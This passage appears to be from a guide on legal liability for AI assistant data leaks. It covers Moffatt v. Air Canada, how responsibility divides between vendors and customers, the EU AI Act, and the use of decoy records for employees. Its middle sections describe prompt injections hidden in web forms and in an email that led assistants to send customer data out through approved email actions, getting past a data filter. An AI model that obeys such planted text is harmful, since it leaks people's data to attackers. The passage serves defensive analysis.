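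In its letter to the state of Nebraska, Meta gave a fuller account of what had happened, what data the attackers could have seen and what it had done in response. Meta admitted that the fault was in its own system, which some companies don't do in their notices. But it didn't mention that the attacks began in April, so a reader who saw only the letter could assume that Meta had caught them quickly. Because a company writes its own notice, the notice is weaker evidence of what happened than of what the company admits.

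### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns wrong advice, not a leak. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

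British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

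The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. A leak doesn't fit this pattern. If Pellworth's assistant gives Ana's address to a stranger, the address is correct, and Ana hasn't relied on anything because she wasn't in the conversation. Moffatt also hadn't manipulated the chatbot, so Rivers didn't have to consider how well a company must protect an assistant against attackers.

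The ruling also carries little legal weight. The private-law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. Business Law Today concedes that the ruling isn't a court decision but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for the actions of their AI tools. That is a sensible assumption for a company, but it goes further than the ruling, which concerned information on a website. Air Canada also lost partly for lack of evidence. It didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, and it gave no information about how its chatbot worked.

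Pellworth would probably still fail if it argued that its assistant is a separate party responsible for its own conduct. The law on leaks through assistants is otherwise unsettled. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have published a decision on a company whose assistant gave a customer's data to a stranger. Until one does, the most useful question is whether the company's security was adequate under Article 32.

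### Dividing responsibility between suppliers and customers

Three kinds of company can contribute to a leak: the developer that trains the model, the vendor whose platform connects it to data and tools, and the customer that configures it. The cause of the leak determines which of them could have prevented it.

| Cause of the leak | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A Microsoft Teams service forwards stolen data to an outside server | The platform vendor |
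| The model follows the paragraph hidden in the foundry's email | The developer can make this rarer; Pellworth can limit the harm |
| Order lookup works for visitors who have not signed in | Pellworth |
| The redundancy list sits in an open folder | Pellworth |

Under the GDPR, if Pellworth and a supplier are both partly responsible for the same harm, Ana can claim full compensation from either. Whichever company pays can then recover a share from the other, but contracts often limit that share. For example, if a contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of £30,000, and a leak caused entirely by the supplier costs Pellworth £200,000, Pellworth would bear £170,000.

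Microsoft and Salesforce divided responsibility differently in 2026, after Capsule reported ShareLeak and PipeLeak, the two attacks that began in web forms. Microsoft treated the problem as a defect in its product. According to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and fixed it on 15 January, with nothing for customers to install. Microsoft also gave the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform.

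Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection was real but called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). It also pointed out that customers could require a person to approve the assistant's actions. When Capsule published its findings in April, Salesforce had not issued a catalogue number or a public advisory.

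Salesforce's position is defensible, because a vendor can't know which of its customers' assistants need to write to strangers. A customer that lets an assistant read public forms, search the whole customer database and send email without approval has made a risky choice, much as Pellworth did with its postcode check. Salesforce had also asked customers to do part of the work after the earlier ForcedLeak flaw. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) reports that the company advised them to list every outside web address their assistants needed.

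Capsule answered that the defaults were insecure, and that an assistant needing approval for every operation isn't really an agent. The second point is exaggerated, because a company could require approval only for emails to outside addresses. The first is much stronger, because many customers never change the defaults, and few understand prompt injection as well as the vendor does. Some also can't detect the theft. In Capsule's tests on Microsoft's platform, a filter for sensitive data was not triggered, because the email went out through an approved Outlook action. Microsoft's safeguards flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was still sent.

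Salesforce soon moved towards Capsule's view. Claw Times reports that Salesforce announced it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and that it now requires a person to confirm, by default, when an assistant acts by email. A customer can presumably still turn this off, but would then find it harder to blame Salesforce for a leak.

Public notice matters as much as the fix, because a patch doesn't undo earlier thefts. Microsoft's customers could search their records from the 52 days between Capsule's discovery of the flaw and the patch, although an attacker might have found it earlier. Customers who never hear about a flaw don't know to search, and they can't notify a regulator of a breach they haven't found. Pellworth's contracts should therefore require suppliers to report security flaws promptly, even if the supplier blames the customer's settings.

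### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, a separate EU law on AI systems, would apply to Pellworth's chat assistant if Pellworth also sold to customers in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists the owner of an in-house chatbot as an example of a provider. Pellworth bought its model but built the assistant around it, so Pellworth is probably both provider and deployer. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle such questions.

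| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Effect on Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 | The chat window should say so at the start |
| Mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 | Pellworth should check whether its assistant's replies are covered |
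| Support staff in learning about AI | In force since February 2025, since softened | Training for staff who run or use the assistants |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Delayed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | None, unless an assistant is used for something like screening job applicants |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the changes that set most of these dates. Companies that break the marking rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

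The AI Act duties now in force don't require an ordinary customer-service assistant to keep information confidential. The Act's rules for high-risk systems include cybersecurity, but they don't apply yet and will rarely cover an assistant that handles refunds. If Pellworth's assistant leaks Ana's address, the GDPR therefore matters far more than the AI Act.

### Personal data in decoys

Pellworth's notice covers 58 customers but not Judith Farrow. She is a fictional decoy, and data protection law covers only living people, so nobody has to be told that a stranger asked for her order. A decoy copied from a real customer could breach the GDPR, which generally forbids using data for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one. The customer would have given Pellworth an address for a delivery, and Pellworth would be using it to catch data thieves when a fictional record would work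 just as well.

Judith, the fictional customer, needs an address, and an impostor might go there. If Pellworth picked a house at random, its residents could get an unpleasant visit because of a record they know nothing about. Pellworth could instead rent a postal address for Judith, which would also let it see whether anyone writes to her.

The alarm usually contains personal data, even if the decoy doesn't. A log entry showing that a named employee opened a decoy document could damage that person's career, so Pellworth has to protect such entries as carefully as its other logs.

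### What employees should know about decoys

The case for keeping decoys secret is that a warned thief can avoid them, as the departing insider in O'Donnell's first trial might have done. But secret monitoring can damage trust. An employee who finds an unannounced decoy may suspect that there are more everywhere and stop reporting files that really are misplaced.

The law favours openness about monitoring. In guidance published in October 2023, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office told employers to inform workers about the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it. The office accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as an investigation of suspected crime or gross misconduct.

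The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar approach. In 2017, it ruled for a Romanian employee whose employer had read his messages, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether he had been warned how far the monitoring would go. Two years later, it accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket, where the employer had good reason to suspect serious theft and the filming lasted ten days. A decoy is less intrusive than a camera because it records only the people who touch it, but it stays in place for years and doesn't depend on prior suspicion.

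Pellworth can follow these rules by announcing the decoys but not their locations. Its staff policy can state that opening a decoy record raises an alarm and that a person investigates before anyone draws conclusions. This may also discourage a curious employee from looking up the directors' salaries. If Pellworth later suspects a particular buyer of stealing supplier prices, a decoy aimed at that buyer would be covert monitoring and would need a much stronger justification.

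### When a false file is an unfair test

A false file's location and contents determine whether it is a fair alarm or an unfair temptation. Suppose Pellworth puts "Directors' bonuses 2026" in a folder that every employee uses. Many honest people would open it, so the alarm would reveal little beyond curiosity. If the same file is several folders deep in an area that only finance staff need, someone from the warehouse has to go looking for it. Sending an employee a link to the file would be worse still, because Pellworth would have prompted the behaviour it was testing.

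An assistant makes it harder to judge whether an employee was looking for a decoy, because its search may return one that the employee has never heard of. Before accusing anyone, the analyst should read the employee's question and check whether the employee then opened the document. After a single retrieval, Pellworth should examine the decoy as well as the employee's actions.

Some decoys would be unfair however well they were placed. A false redundancy list might attract the people Pellworth wants to catch, but a frightened employee could show it to colleagues before anyone explained that it was fake. A false medical or disciplinary record about a real colleague could harm that person if it spread in the same way. A fake supplier contract is much less likely to cause such harm, so Pellworth should use one instead.
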